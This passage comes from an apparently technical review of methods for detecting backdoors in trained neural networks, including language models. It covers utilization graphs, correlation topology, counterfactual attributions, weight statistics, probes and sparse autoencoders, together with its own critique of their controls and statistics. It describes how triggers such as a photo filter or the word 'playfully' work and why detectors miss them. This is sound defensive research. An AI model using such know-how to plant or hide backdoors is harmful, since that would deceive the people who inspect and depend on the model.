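The main result at this level is for class 25 in ResNet101. The team drew one graph for the clean class, measured on clean images, and two graphs for poisoned networks from different seeds, measured on images with the Kelvin filter. In both poisoned graphs, the first of the three patterns was broken between layer1.1 and layer1.2. These two blocks have the same internal design, so channel counts cannot explain the break.

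The filtered images also gave lower utilization at the start of the network. Reese and colleagues report that it fell by about 10 percentage points at maxpool, conv1, bn1 and the ReLU, which is a loss of 6.4 bits in units with 64 channels. This drop is several times larger than the variation between seeds that the team measured elsewhere, so it is very unlikely to come from chance variation in training.

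It may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because the graphs compare condition D with condition A, which differ in both the network and the pictures.

Bajcsy and colleagues attribute the drop to the images. The Kelvin filter leaves fewer distinct colours, so the images produce fewer distinct states and the utilization of some units falls. This reasoning applies equally to a clean network. In an invented example, a two-channel unit in a clean network produces a different state for each of blue sky, grey road, red sign and green tree, all equally common. Its entropy is 2 bits and its utilization is 100%. If a filter makes sky and road look the same to this unit, three states remain, with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and utilization falls to 75%.

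A filter might not lower utilization in every network, because it could push some values across zero and split one common state into several. Its effect in the clean model therefore has to be measured. The drop is large in the first four operations, where the network has done almost nothing to the raw colours yet, which suggests looking there.

The same units also varied between the two poisoned networks. In their drawing, Reese and colleagues circle the differences at maxpool, the ReLU, the first convolution and parts of layer1.0. Two networks with the same backdoor therefore differ in the region that was supposed to distinguish poisoned models from clean ones at the level of the whole graph. The break between layer1.1 and layer1.2 is better evidence because it appears in both poisoned networks, but it still needs to be compared with the clean network run on filtered images as a control.

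#### A drop where the theory expected a rise

Reese and colleagues assume that encoding a hidden class will increase the utilization of some units, much like the hypothesis behind the small simulated networks. The Kelvin filter lowered utilization in the units they singled out.

This doesn't refute the assumption, which could be about all the states a poisoned network uses for everything it has learned. If filtered images produce states that ordinary images never do, the total grows even though the filtered images alone produce fewer states than the ordinary ones. One could test this by pooling ordinary and filtered images of a sign, measuring the poisoned network's entropy on the mixture and comparing it with a clean network's entropy on the same mixture. The mixture should contain 2,500 images in all, since a larger sample would by itself raise the score.

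But an inspector cannot tell from the assumption as it stands whether to look for a rise or a fall in utilization. A rise would fit the theory directly, and a fall fits it only with a second explanation about colours.

#### Why the deep layers stay blue

All the changes described so far are in the first few layers. ResNet101 has 104 convolutions, and only the first 11 belong to the initial layer and the first group of blocks. The drawings could hardly have revealed a change in the last group. Their colour scale runs from 1% to 31%, but no convolution in that group can exceed 4% with 2,500 images, so its units appear blue even if they change.

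The percentage also shrinks real changes. Suppose that a trigger removes exactly one bit of entropy from a unit:

| Channels in the unit | Fall in utilization |
|---|---|
| 64 | 1.6 points |
| 256 | 0.4 points |
| 512 | 0.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.05 points |

A change of 0.05 points is invisible on a 30-point scale. Plotting the loss in bits, or each unit's value relative to its own maximum, could make changes in the deep layers visible.

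This matters because the backdoor must have some effect in the deep layers. Near the input, a filtered stop sign is still a picture of a stop sign with odd colours, but by the output, the poisoned network scores it as a different sign. Somewhere in between, the network's activity must begin to favour the target class, yet the coloured graphs are least sensitive in the later part of the network, where it forms its final answer. Reese and colleagues suggest more cautiously that a changed pattern of utilization could become a coarse indicator of tampering. Such an indicator only has to differ between clean and poisoned models, whereas an explanation has to show where the backdoor acts.

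### One node: what happens to the states of layer1.2.conv2

At the lowest level, the team examined the states themselves instead of utilization. They chose layer1.2.conv2, which had stood out in the whole graph, and compared 2,500 ordinary images of a pedestrian-crossing stop sign with 2,500 images of the same sign under the Kelvin filter.

| | Ordinary images | Filtered images |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 7,840,000 | 7,840,000 |
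| Different states | 5,366,576 | 3,734,889 |
| Average observations per state | 1.46 | 2.10 |
| Utilization | 33% | 30.6% |
| Entropy | 21.1 bits | 19.6 bits |

The averages and entropies can be calculated from the other figures. The filtered images produced 30% fewer states, but utilization fell by only 2.4 points because entropy is logarithmic. The change is clearer in how often states repeat, since a typical observation from the filtered images shares its state with about nine others, compared with two or three for the ordinary images.

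Here, too, the filter's effect on the pictures is enough to explain why the number of states fell rather than rose. Reese and colleagues also attribute the drop to colours that have become more similar.

#### Is a gap of 2.4 points large?

Bajcsy and colleagues trained three networks from different seeds and found that utilization varied between them with a standard deviation of up to 1.34 points. The 2.4-point gap is 1.8 times that standard deviation. If the two values come from different networks, both vary by chance, and the standard deviation of their difference is about 1.9 points. The gap is then 1.3 standard deviations, which is not unusual for chance variation.

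The standard deviation of 1.34 points is uncertain because it comes from only three networks. If the values are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 8.4 points. However, 1.34 is the highest standard deviation the team found, so the variation is often smaller. The value of 30.6% is also well below the range for ordinary images at layer1.2.conv2, which was 33.0% to 33.6%.

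If both values come from the same poisoned network, the comparison is stronger, because that network's peculiarities affect both equally. The relevant variation is then in the drop from ordinary to filtered images, which one would measure in each of the three poisoned and three clean networks. If utilization also fell by about 2.4 points in the clean networks, the gap would be real but would not be evidence about the backdoor. I would guess that the clean networks show at least part of the drop, but the published numbers are not enough to check this.

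The preprint gives the count 3,633 in its results for the filtered images and again in another table, for an unrelated class of clean images. Two histograms with millions of states could contain the same four-digit number by chance, but a copying error is also possible. None of the calculations here use this count.

#### The 35 shared states

At this level, the ordinary images of the stop sign had 1,750 common states, meaning states that occur more than 100 times in 2,500 images. Only 35 of these were also common in the filtered images.

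To see what these states represent, the team marked in red everywhere they occurred in an image. In ordinary images, the red areas covered sky, stretches of road without shadows and several small clusters inside the sign. In filtered images, the common states followed the earth tones instead, so sky, road and the interior of the sign merged into one group. When the team marked only the 35 shared states, almost nothing was red except a few pixels in a yellowish tree and on the red rim of a sign. Reese and colleagues conclude that a poisoned model has "completely independent" states for clean and poisoned images of a sign, even though the two look very similar to a person.

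That conclusion is too strong, because two states count as different if they differ in even one of 64 channels. Suppose the filter flips each channel independently with a probability of 5%, or about three of the 64 on average. The chance that a state stays unchanged is then 0.95^64, or less than 4%. A unit could therefore respond in nearly the same way to both kinds of image even though very few of its states match exactly. Counting the channels that differ would distinguish a slight change from a complete one.

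The comparison also requires both sets of states to come from the same network, because channels have no common order across training runs. Within the poisoned network, a small overlap does show that the filter changes the states. Testing whether it changes them more than in a clean network again requires condition B, the clean model on filtered images. Running those images through one clean ResNet101 would take less than half an hour, based on the team's timings.

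A state can be common without occurring in many images. One image supplies 3,136 observations at this unit, so a single photograph with a large plain sky can produce the same state more than 100 times. Reese and colleagues suggest that one largely red filtered image contains many features common to all the poisoned images, but it may instead have supplied many of those repetitions itself. Counting the images in which a state occurs, rather than the positions, would settle this.

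The lack of matched pairs, which Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge, weakens this comparison the most. If one set had plain skies or empty roads that the other lacked, the overlap would shrink whatever the filter did. Comparing two sets of unfiltered images of the same sign, with different backgrounds, would show how many common states to expect the sets to share. Without that number, it is hard to say how small an overlap of 35 is.

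Much of the red area lies outside the sign. Each position in layer1.2.conv2 receives information from a patch of 35 by 35 pixels, about 2.4% of the image, so a position in the sky has no information about which sign is in the picture. It can respond to the filter, and a poisoned network may have learned to respond to it more strongly, but it cannot represent the rule that a filtered stop sign belongs to the target class. If the sign is larger than the patch, even a position inside the sign receives information from only part of it. The network has to combine information about the sign and the filter in later layers, and the states at this unit do not show where.

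#### The same unit at two levels

The team examined layer1.2.conv2 both within the whole graph and on its own, and the two results are hard to reconcile. In the three poisoned Round 4 models, ordinary images gave values between 29.5% and 31.5% at this unit, which helped distinguish those models from the clean one. In the models trained for the study, ordinary images gave about 33% even when the model was poisoned, while filtered images gave 30.6%.

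A value of 30.6% would thus indicate poisoned training in the first experiment and an active trigger in the second. Both sets of measurements can be correct, because the experiments used different models with different signs. But an inspector who found 30.6% at this unit in an unfamiliar network could not tell whether poisoned training, a trigger in the images or the colours of the signs had caused it.

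## Statistical comparisons across many clean and poisoned models

Researchers cannot tell from one clean model how much clean models differ from each other, so the results of the NIST team's comparison of four fingerprints could easily be due to chance. Other groups have trained or collected hundreds of clean and poisoned networks. With 70 clean networks, a researcher can measure how much a quantity varies without a backdoor and check whether the poisoned networks fall outside that range.

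Showing that clean and poisoned networks differ on average is much easier than reliably classifying a single network. With 70 networks of each kind, a t-test (the standard test for comparing two averages) is significant at the 99% level once the averages are about 0.44 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a randomly chosen poisoned network would then have a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one only 62% of the time. This probability is the AUC (area under the curve), the usual score for backdoor detectors. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every poisoned network scores above every clean one.

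Most researchers in this area aim for a high AUC. Locating the backdoor is a separate task, and some of the best detectors do not locate it.

### Loops among correlated neurons

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, built a graph from the activity of a network's neurons instead of its wiring. They ran a set of images through the network and calculated the correlation ρ between the activations of each pair of neurons. The distance between two neurons is 1 − ρ, so neurons that always rise and fall together have a distance of 0, and uncorrelated neurons have a distance of 1. The graph links every pair of neurons, including those in distant layers with no direct connection.

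They described the shape of this graph with persistent homology, a technique from topology that follows a graph as a distance threshold rises. A link appears when the threshold reaches its length, and a triangle fills in once all three of its sides are present. Take an invented network of four neurons in a ring, where neighbours have a correlation of 0.7 and opposite neurons 0.4:

- Below a threshold of 0.3, there are four separate components.
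- At 0.3, the sides of the ring appear, which leaves one component and one loop.
- At 0.6, the diagonals appear, triangles fill the ring and the loop disappears.

Three components "die" at 0.3 by merging with another, and the loop has a persistence of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Like utilization, these values don't depend on the order of the neurons.

For the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained 70 ResNet18 networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another 70 on a version in which some images carried a small mark (the trigger) and a wrong label. All 140 networks then processed the same mixture of ordinary and triggered images. Because the clean networks also saw the trigger, a response that it produces in every network cannot explain a difference between the groups. But each network's correlations were calculated from both kinds of image together, so a difference may reflect both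 the backdoor's activity and lasting effects of poisoned training.

Two measurements differed significantly between clean and poisoned networks at the 99% level. In the poisoned networks, components merged at smaller distances, which means that the neurons were more strongly correlated, and the most persistent loop lasted longer. Zheng and colleagues traced this loop back to its neurons. It often contained a link between a layer near the input and one near the output in poisoned networks, but hardly ever in clean ones. They interpret the link as a shortcut from the neurons that detect the trigger to the neurons that decide the answer.

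Two distant neurons can form a shortcut in this sense without being directly connected. Their activations become correlated whenever both respond to the trigger, even if the signal passes through every layer in between. When the inputs mix ordinary and triggered images, the definition of a backdoor nearly implies such a correlation, because a shallow neuron that detects the trigger and a deep neuron that favours the wrong digit will both activate when the trigger is present. A clean network may also have the shallow neuron, but there is no reason to expect its deep neurons to activate with it. The loops are therefore good evidence that the trigger's signal reaches the deep layers, but weaker evidence about the route it takes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that more than one loop can represent the same topological feature, so the list of neurons depends partly on the algorithm.

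The paper supports the experiment with two theorems, which it calls a sanity check. The first proves that, for a certain artificial data set, there are a clean and a poisoned network, each with two hidden layers of four neurons, whose loops differ greatly. It doesn't prove that clean and poisoned networks generally differ. The second shows that with enough images a network's measured topology comes close to its true topology, and that the number of images needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. This rules out a shortage of images as the cause of a difference, but not chance variation between training runs. Only the comparison across the 140 networks can address that variation.

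An inspector rarely has triggered images, so the detector based on these findings starts from a few clean images and changes them one pixel or small patch at a time. The two measurements still differed significantly between clean and poisoned networks. So part of the difference appears without the real trigger, although a changed patch may act a little like one. The detector reduces each network to 12 topological numbers, which a small neural network classifies. Its AUC was 0.97 for ResNet18 networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A classifier that used the correlations directly scored 0.81 on the CIFAR-10 networks. On networks from Round 1 of TrojAI, the topological detector scored 0.87 for ResNet50 and 0.69 for DenseNet121, an architecture in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers. The 12 numbers don't identify the neurons in the loop,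 so an inspector has to go back to the graph to find those neurons.

### Neurons that favour a class the image does not show

In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) examined individual neurons in the second-to-last layer. The final layer calculates each class's score by multiplying each of these neurons' activations by a weight and adding up the results. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 for "speed limit" adds 1 to the speed limit score, even when the picture is a stop sign and the network classifies it correctly. A counterfactual attribution is a neuron's contribution to a class other than the one the network chose.

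The procedure needs only clean images and treats every class in turn as the possible target:

1. Average each neuron's contribution to that class over the clean images, and rank the neurons.
2. Starting from the top of the ranking, raise more and more neurons to twice the highest activation in the layer.
3. Record how the network's accuracy on the clean images falls.

Sikka and colleagues expected a poisoned network's accuracy to collapse early because a few neurons, which they call "ghost neurons", carry most of the trigger's influence. They also argue mathematically that training a trigger to work despite small changes in the image concentrates its influence on few neurons. Clean images can reveal ghost neurons only if those neurons also respond to ordinary features of the target class. In one poisoned network they examined, the neurons with high contributions on triggered images also had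 high contributions on clean ones. One of these, neuron 137, responded to both the trigger and other parts of the image.

This method comes closer to an explanation than a verdict alone because it lists suspect neurons, but it produces such a list for a clean network too. Increasing the activation of neurons that favour "speed limit" will also make a clean network misread stop signs, only more gradually, so the list means little unless we know how fast accuracy normally falls. Sikka and colleagues learned this by training a second neural network on the accuracy curves of many clean and poisoned models. They treated the curves for different classes as an unordered set, so the same detector could handle models with 5 classes or 25.

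One version of the detector had an AUC of 0.95 on 810 digit classifiers and 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72 on the first three rounds of TrojAI. The Round 2 models show where it had trouble:

| Poisoned models in Round 2 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Polygon triggers | 0.83 |
| Filter triggers | 0.65 |
| One source class | 0.55 |
| Two source classes | 0.63 |
| All classes as source classes | 0.95 |
| Poisoning rate of 29% or more | 0.78 |
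| Poisoning rate below 29% | 0.62 |

With a single source class, the detector was barely better than chance. Averaging over clean images of all classes may hide neurons that affect the answer only when features of the source class are present. The detector was also weak on filter triggers, which is discouraging because NIST's most detailed example uses one, the Kelvin filter. Sikka and colleagues suggest that a trigger spread over the whole image is harder to trace to a few neurons.

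### Verdicts from the weights alone

*DeBUGCN* (Vartak, Hossain and Oates, 2025) builds graphs from a network's weights, which requires no images. It turns the last layer into a graph whose nodes are the layer's inputs and the classes, with every weight as a link between them. Each node has summary statistics of its weights, such as their mean, minimum, maximum and a histogram. A graph convolutional network updates each node's numbers three times by combining them with those of its neighbours, then averages over all nodes and classifies the original network as clean or poisoned. Some versions add a second graph made from the filters of the first convolution.

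| Networks | Clean | Poisoned | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fixed trigger | 400 | 400 | 98.4% |
| MNIST, moving trigger | 400 | 400 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | 150 | 150 | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, moving trigger | 150 | 150 | 99.9% |
| TrojAI Round 1, ResNet50 | 160 | 273 | 87.6% |
| TrojAI Round 1, DenseNet121 | 175 | 144 | 84.1% |
| TrojAI Round 1, both | 335 | 417 | 85.4% |

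The fixed trigger is a small square in the bottom right corner, and the moving trigger is the same square at a random position in each image. Vartak and colleagues expected the moving trigger to spread the backdoor over different nodes in different networks, yet the detector's accuracy did not fall. This result is less impressive because only the square's position varied. The trigger made every poisoned MNIST network classify zeros as nines and every poisoned CIFAR-10 network classify aeroplanes as trucks, so the detector could succeed by learning the traces of one particular backdoor. The TrojAI networks are a harder test because their triggers have many shapes, sizes and colours.

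For the TrojAI ResNet50 networks, the distribution of the weights seems to matter more than the links. When the node descriptions contained the mean, minimum and maximum but no histogram, accuracy was 59.5%, below the 63% from calling every network poisoned. Adding the histogram raised it to 87.6%. Vartak and colleagues saw differences in the spread of the weights when they plotted individual clean and poisoned networks, but the pattern did not hold for every pair, so no simple threshold would work.

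They also tested whether the order of the nodes matters by swapping 1,000 random pairs of nodes, along with their weights, in each MNIST network. The detector's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 94.4% on the test networks and from 96.6% to 80% on the training networks. The swaps change only the numbering of the nodes, so a method that ignores order should have given nearly the same results. Either random variation in training the detector was unusually large, or something in the procedure still depended on the order.

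#### Statistics for every layer

Teams in the TrojAI programme applied weight analysis to entire networks. Reese and colleagues list the statistics, which include the mean, median, spread, skewness and extremes of the weights, and several measures of each weight matrix. One can calculate these statistics for a whole layer or for each channel, then train a classifier on them, such as a random forest (a large set of decision trees).

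Many of the matrix measures use singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. The stable rank, for example, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with singular values 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 12/4 = 3, while one with 6, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 44/36, or about 1.2. A backdoor that added one strong direction to a layer would therefore lower its stable rank. (The formulas in the final report define the denominator in a way that would make the stable rank 1 for every matrix, evidently by mistake.)

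Another method, linear weight analysis, puts all the weights into one long list, subtracts the weights of a reference model and sorts the values so that the order of neurons doesn't matter. Subtraction is most useful when both models started from the same pretrained weights. If a weight is 0.80 in a clean reference and 0.83 in the suspect, subtraction leaves the 0.03 that comes from the later training. If each model started from its own random weights, as many TrojAI models did, little cancels. Even with a shared starting point, other clean models that started from the same weights are needed to tell whether 0.03 is unusual. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models and when such reference models are available.

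A team from SRI International, a research institute, built classifiers that ignore the order of neurons by design. The simplest example is a function of three numbers that includes terms up to the second power. In general it has 13 adjustable coefficients, but if swapping the numbers must not change the result, only four remain:

f(x) = a + b Σxᵢ + c Σxᵢ² + d (Σxᵢ)²

A detector with fewer coefficients needs fewer example models for training. The team also made some detectors ignore the order of the layers, to help them work on unfamiliar architectures. This may improve their verdicts, but it also prevents them from identifying which layer contains an anomaly.

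#### Results by round, and the effect of size

Reese and colleagues report these results for the detectors based on weight statistics:

| TrojAI round | Task | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 |
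| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes, and lower is better. A detector that assigned every model a 50% probability of being poisoned would score 0.69. The weight statistics did only slightly better than that in Round 13 and worse in Round 18, although the Round 18 AUC of 0.72 shows that they ranked models better than chance. The table has no round of traffic-sign classifiers. The closest task, object detection, has the second-lowest AUC.

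For one fixed data set and trigger type, Reese and colleagues also found that detection became less accurate as the models grew. They explain that a large model can combine many small weight changes into a strong effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that a trigger has to raise a neuron's input by 1 and that all the neuron's incoming activations are 1. With 100 incoming weights, each has to change by 0.01, and with 10,000, by only 0.0001. Ordinary weights also shrink as layers get wider, but more slowly, typically with the square root of the number of inputs, so they would be around 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The change therefore falls from a tenth of a typical weight to a hundredth, and a statistic such as the largest weight in the layer would hardly differ from that of a clean model.

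Spare capacity should have a similar effect. If a large network has learned an easy task, many of its weights matter little, and their random variation can hide the backdoor. But Reese and colleagues are cautious about the measured trend because other things changed along with model size. Larger models yield more statistics, so a detector needs more example models to learn from, and backdoors may be easier to see in ResNet-like architectures than in others.

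### When a detector learns the wrong difference

A detector overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training models that do not help with new ones. The risk is large here because there are only a few hundred example networks, each described by thousands or millions of numbers. A linear classifier can separate almost any n points, with any labels, if each point has at least n − 1 coordinates. The last layer of a ResNet50 with five classes has 10,240 weights, and Vartak and colleagues trained on 346 such networks. A linear classifier could therefore have sorted those 346 perfectly even if the labels "clean" and "poisoned" had been assigned at random. Only its accuracy on other networks would show whether it had learned anything about backdoors.

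Even test accuracy can overstate how well a method works if researchers use it to choose the method. Vartak and colleagues tried five sets of node features with three kinds of graph. On the combined TrojAI set, test accuracy ranged from 70.6% to 85.4%, and the 85.4% in the table is the best of the 15 results. The test set contained 151 networks, so chance alone would move a single result by about three percentage points. The TrojAI contest reduced the problem of choosing methods by their test accuracy by keeping its test models hidden.

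A network's architecture can also help predict whether it is poisoned. In the combined set, 63% of the ResNet50 networks have a backdoor but only 45% of the DenseNet121 networks do. Labelling every ResNet50 poisoned and every DenseNet121 clean would be right 60% of the time without looking for a backdoor. Sikka and colleagues' comparison of architectures may have a stronger form of this problem, because they describe each subset as all the clean models plus poisoned models from one architecture. A detector could then gain accuracy by recognising the architecture.

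Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ARCGEN*, measured what happens when a detector meets an architecture that was absent from its training. Their detector, ArcGen, has no access to the inside of a network. It submits a set of artificial images, which training has optimized for this purpose, and reads the probabilities that the network assigns to each class. Because these probabilities also depend on the architecture, ArcGen passes them through two additional "alignment" layers before reaching a verdict. Training shapes these layers in two ways:

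- A second classifier tries to identify the architecture from the aligned features, and the training rewards features that make it fail.
- Models with the same backdoor but different architectures have to end up with similar features.

Yang and colleagues also set randomly chosen weights in the example models to zero during training, to imitate unfamiliar architectures. They used 256 clean and 256 poisoned networks for each of three architectures and trained the test networks on separate images. The table gives the AUC for classifiers of real traffic signs whose trigger is a small patch. MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) is an earlier detector that also relies on optimized images but has no alignment layers.

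| Architecture | In the detector's training? | MNTD | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | yes | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SENet18 | yes | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | yes | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | no | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | no | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | no | 0.52 | 0.62 |

MNTD was close to chance on all three unfamiliar architectures, which means much of what it had learned applied only to the familiar ones. ArcGen did much better but was still weak on EfficientNetB0. When Yang and colleagues removed the alignment layers, ArcGen's overall AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.54. On ImageNet photographs, ArcGen scored between 0.80 and 0.88 for vision transformers, although it was trained only on convolutional networks.

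The choice of example models made a large difference. Yang and colleagues tried eight combinations of training architectures on the traffic signs. The AUC for EfficientNetB0 was between 0.73 and 0.90 in the six combinations that included MobileNetV2, and 0.49 and 0.62 in the two that did not, probably because EfficientNetB0 uses building blocks derived from MobileNetV2. More architectures did not always help, since one combination of two did better on EfficientNetB0 than another of three. A reference set apparently needs clean and poisoned models that resemble the suspect, and an inspector with an unusual network may not have any.

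Similarly, Reese and colleagues found that a method that worked on images often failed on language models, and the teams had to do substantial new work for each domain. Clean models can also have natural weaknesses that behave like backdoors, and these may cause false alarms in a detector.

### From a verdict to a location

ArcGen shows that a detector can classify a network correctly without explaining its internal workings. ArcGen's detector receives only class probabilities, so if two networks gave the same probabilities for all the images it uses, it would give the same result for both, even if one carried its backdoor mainly in the early layers and the other mainly in the late ones.

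DeBUGCN, which reads the weights, may detect a change in the last layer, but the layer that recognises the trigger could be much earlier. A random forest trained on statistics from all layers can be used to rank the layers by how much they contributed to its classifications. That ranking applies to the population of models rather than to the suspect network, and if two layers contain the same information, the forest may rely on only one of them. The loops of correlated neurons and the ghost neurons are more useful for explanation because they identify particular neurons in a particular network. However, the high AUC supports only the classification of networks as clean or poisoned. To check whether the identified neurons carry the backdoor, one would have to compare them with neurons known to carry it, or change them and see whether the backdoor stops working.

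Poisoned training can also leave differences unrelated to the hidden rule, since only the poisoned networks were trained on thousands of images with a coloured square. A third group of networks, trained on the triggered images with correct labels, would help to separate the effects of the rule from those of exposure to the square. If a unit differs between clean and poisoned networks but not between the third group and the poisoned networks, the difference probably reflects exposure to the square.

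Researchers could use a population of models to locate a backdoor more directly by testing each unit separately, but they would have to allow for the number of tests. Among the 286 probes of a ResNet101, about three would pass a test at the 1% level by chance. The ResNet101 networks that Bajcsy and colleagues have already trained would be enough for a stricter test. Each of the four training designs has three clean networks and three with a filter backdoor, which can be grouped in 20 ways, so the four designs together allow 20⁴, or 160,000, groupings. The probability that a unit would separate the two kinds perfectly in the predicted direction by chance would be 1 in 160,000, or about 1 in 560 after allowing for 286 units. The test would compare how much each network's utilization changes when the filter is added, which again requires the missing condition B.

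## Experiments that test both models on both clean and triggered inputs

Once both models exist, running triggered inputs through the clean one takes little extra work. The NIST study lacks this condition, which is needed to measure the trigger's effect on the clean model and subtract it from the effect on the poisoned model. A few groups have measured all four combinations of model and input, and in one case an additional control overturned an apparently positive result.

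### Attribution maps for a clean and a poisoned model

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built *TrojanZoo*, an open-source platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences on image classifiers. In one experiment, they made attribution maps for a clean model and a poisoned model on 100 images, each with and without the trigger. An attribution map marks the parts of an image that count in favour of a class. They used Grad-CAM, which weights each channel of a late convolutional layer by how strongly the class score depends on it, then adds the weighted channels into one map.

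They made one map for the image's original class and another for the attacker's target class. Then they measured how much each map changed when they added the trigger, as an average absolute difference per pixel:

| | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for the original class | 0.08% | 0.63% | 0.55 points |
| Map for the target class | 0.12% | 8.52% | 8.40 points |

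The trigger hardly changes the clean model's maps, so its effect on an ordinary network explains almost none of the 8.52%. The subtraction is slightly inexact because these numbers are distances, which don't show the direction of a change. If the trigger alone alters both models' maps in the same way, the backdoor-specific change could be from 8.52 − 0.12 = 8.40 to 8.52 + 0.12 = 8.64 points. For the original class, the range is 0.55 to 0.71 points.

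The control makes little difference here, probably because most of the triggers Pang and colleagues study are small patches. The control would matter more for a photo filter such as Kelvin, which could change a clean model's maps considerably.

The 8.40 points measure a change in which image regions support the target class. They don't identify any part of the network, because Grad-CAM adds up the channels and the map doesn't show which ones contributed. An experimenter who has the triggered images also already knows where the trigger is. The result comes from a single pair of models, although a 70-fold gap is unlikely to be chance. Pang and colleagues suggest that such maps could help detect attacks, but add that an attacker might learn to deceive such detectors.

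### The most active neurons near the output

Another measurement by Pang and colleagues does look inside the network. They listed the most active neurons in the second-to-last layer for clean inputs, made the same list for triggered inputs, and calculated how little the two lists overlap:

neuron-separation ratio = 1 − (neurons on both lists) / (neurons on at least one list)

The ratio is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they share nothing. It was 0.03 for the clean model and between 0.54 and 0.65 for models poisoned with six different attacks. If both lists have the same length, these ratios mean that the clean model kept about 98% of its most active neurons when the trigger appeared, while the poisoned models kept 52% to 63%.

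The NIST team had no such reference when it found that only 35 of 1,750 common states survived the Kelvin filter. In this experiment, the trigger replaces almost none of the clean model's top neurons, so the backdoor causes nearly all the replacement in the poisoned models.

But this layer is one step before the output, and the trigger has changed the output. A clean network will also use different neurons there for a stop sign than for a speed limit sign. The ratio for two ordinary images of different classes would show how much of the 0.54 to 0.65 comes from the change of class alone. If that ratio were also about 0.6, the triggered images might be activating the ordinary neurons of the target class, and the layer might contain no special backdoor neurons.

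### A sparse autoencoder and a harmless control word

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network meant to separate these things. Its encoder turns the activations at one point of the original network into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder reconstructs the activations from that list. Each position in the list is called a feature. Since only a few features can be active at once, training encourages each one to represent a single recognisable thing.

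Reese and colleagues tried to find a backdoor this way in two language models from the TrojAI contest. Both use the RoBERTa architecture and answer questions about a passage of text. Model 80 is clean, while model 8 is poisoned and answers "playfully" whenever that word appears in the passage. The team trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the output of the MLP (the fully connected part) in each of the 12 layers. Many features looked meaningful. In the clean model, one in layer 1 was often active for words about quantity, and one in layer 4 for words about relative time, especially the past.

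The hypothesis was that the trigger would significantly change the set of active features in the poisoned model but not in the clean one. To test it, the team collected features from three kinds of Wikipedia text:

- text without the trigger
- text with the trigger, "playfully"
- text with a false trigger, "talkative", which is about as common as "playfully" but has no link to the backdoor

Texts that contain "playfully" probably also cover different subjects from other texts. To limit this problem, the team recorded features only at neutral words on chosen topics, such as years, US cities and sports. In a sentence that mentions 2024, for example, they kept only the features active at "2024".

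They compared two sets of features using intersection over union, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In an invented example, features 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active at years in ordinary text, and features 1, 2, 3 and 5 are active at years in triggered text. The sets share three of the five features, so the value is 0.6. A backdoor feature should make this value lower in the poisoned model than in the clean one.

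In several layers, the overlap between ordinary text and text containing "playfully" was lower in the poisoned model than in the clean one. The same was true for "talkative", which activates no backdoor in either model. With only the four usual conditions, which leave out "talkative", the drop for "playfully" would have looked like a sign of the backdoor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both words give an overlap of 0.60 in the clean model and 0.50 in the poisoned one. Each word shows a drop of 0.10, so subtracting the drop for "talkative" from the drop for "playfully" leaves zero. For whatever reason, the poisoned model's features at neutral words varied more from text to text.

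The four-way subtraction assumes that a change of input affects both networks equally unless the backdoor is involved. Testing a false trigger in both models showed that this assumption failed here. Reese and colleagues conclude that they cannot say the autoencoders learned a feature related to the backdoor, but add that autoencoders might still be able to learn one.

This test could have missed a real backdoor. A question-answering model of this type scores every word as a possible start or end of the answer, so the backdoor only has to raise the score of "playfully" and doesn't have to change anything at "2024", where the team was looking. The inputs were also pieces of Wikipedia rather than questions with a passage, so the backdoor may not have been fully active on them.

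### Probes on poisoned models, and attention to trigger words

The TrojAI report also describes a much more successful search that used no clean model. The team built a linear probe, a simple classifier on a network's activations, by averaging the activations over inputs that set off the backdoor and subtracting the average over all other inputs. The result is a direction in the space of activations, and an input gets a high score if its activations point that way.

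The team used the first 40, by number, of 209 language models trained for Round 19 of the contest. They trained a separate probe for each backdoor after every block of the network. They cut off each triggered text right after the trigger and used only the activations at the last position. An input counted as positive if it contained the trigger and the model then produced the attacker's text within 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).

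Reese and colleagues report a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993, using the best layer for each backdoor. For almost all backdoors, the probes stopped improving after about the fourth layer, and the team suggests that most of the backdoor behaviour appears there.

A second set of probes shows how easily a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. In the first set, the clean texts ended at a random word, and probes did quite well even on the input embeddings, before the network had processed anything, because they could recognise the trigger's last word. In the second set, the clean texts ended with that same word, without the rest of the trigger, and the probes on the input embeddings fell to chance.

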